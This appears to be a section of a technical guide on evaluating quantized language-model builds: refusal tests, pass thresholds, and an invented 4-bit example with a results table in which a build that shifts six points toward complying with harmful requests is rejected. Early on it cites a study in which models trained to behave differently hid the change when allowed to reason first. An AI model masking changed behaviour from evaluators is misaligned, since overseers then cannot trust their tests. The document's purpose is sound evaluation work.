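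The evidence for the refusal test comes mainly from Kaya's three small models and Kadadekar's six. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) supports running the test with reasoning both on and off. It trained two small models to behave differently and found that letting them reason before answering could hide the change. A single overall score would also have missed the change, because it affected only some kinds of behaviour. It is uncertain whether this applies to compressed models, so the extra runs are a precaution.

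The need to reset confidence thresholds follows from how they work. The gradual release is a judgement based on how many replies it takes to detect rare failures. The acceptable loss is also a judgement, and it should probably be smaller for compliance with dangerous requests than for an occasional wrong answer.

Requiring a build to pass every test also raises the chance of rejecting a sound one. If a sound build has an 80% chance of passing each of four independent tests, it has only a 41% chance of passing them all. Raising the chance for each test to 95% brings the overall chance to 81%, but at 10% churn and a five-point margin this takes about 520 prompts per test instead of 340. An evaluator can instead add prompts when a result is inconclusive, using a rule fixed in advance that accounts for analyzing the results twice.

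### An imagined 4-bit build

The following example and its figures are invented. A company wants a 4-bit copy of an 8-billion-parameter chat model to answer customers' questions from product manuals of up to 32,000 tokens. It will accept a loss of at most five points on each test.

Perplexity rises by 3.1% on WikiText-2 and 3.6% on the manuals, so the build would pass a perplexity gate with a 5% tolerance. The most likely token changes at 8% of positions. The company then runs tests of 600 prompts each.

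| Test | Changed for the worse | Changed for the better | Net loss (points) | 90% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer questions | 38 | 26 | 2.0 | −0.2 to 4.2 | Pass |
| Facts in full-length manuals, 4-bit cache | 66 | 12 | 9.0 | 6.7 to 11.3 | Fail |
| Facts in full-length manuals, 8-bit cache | 20 | 14 | 1.0 | −0.6 to 2.6 | Pass |
| Harmful requests, 8-bit cache | 58 | 22 | 6.0 | 3.6 to 8.4 | Fail |

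The build passes on customer questions, and its answers are no longer than the original's, but it fails at retrieval from long manuals. The company suspects the 4-bit cache and switches to an 8-bit one, which fixes retrieval but uses somewhat more memory. When the company repeats the earlier steps with the new cache, the results are similar.

On harmful requests, 58 of the candidate's replies change from refusal to compliance and 22 change the other way. The null build's counts are 24 and 27, which nearly cancel out. The candidate's net shift is six points toward compliance, and its interval extends well beyond the five-point margin. The company rejects the build and starts again at the second step with a different 4-bit format of the same model.
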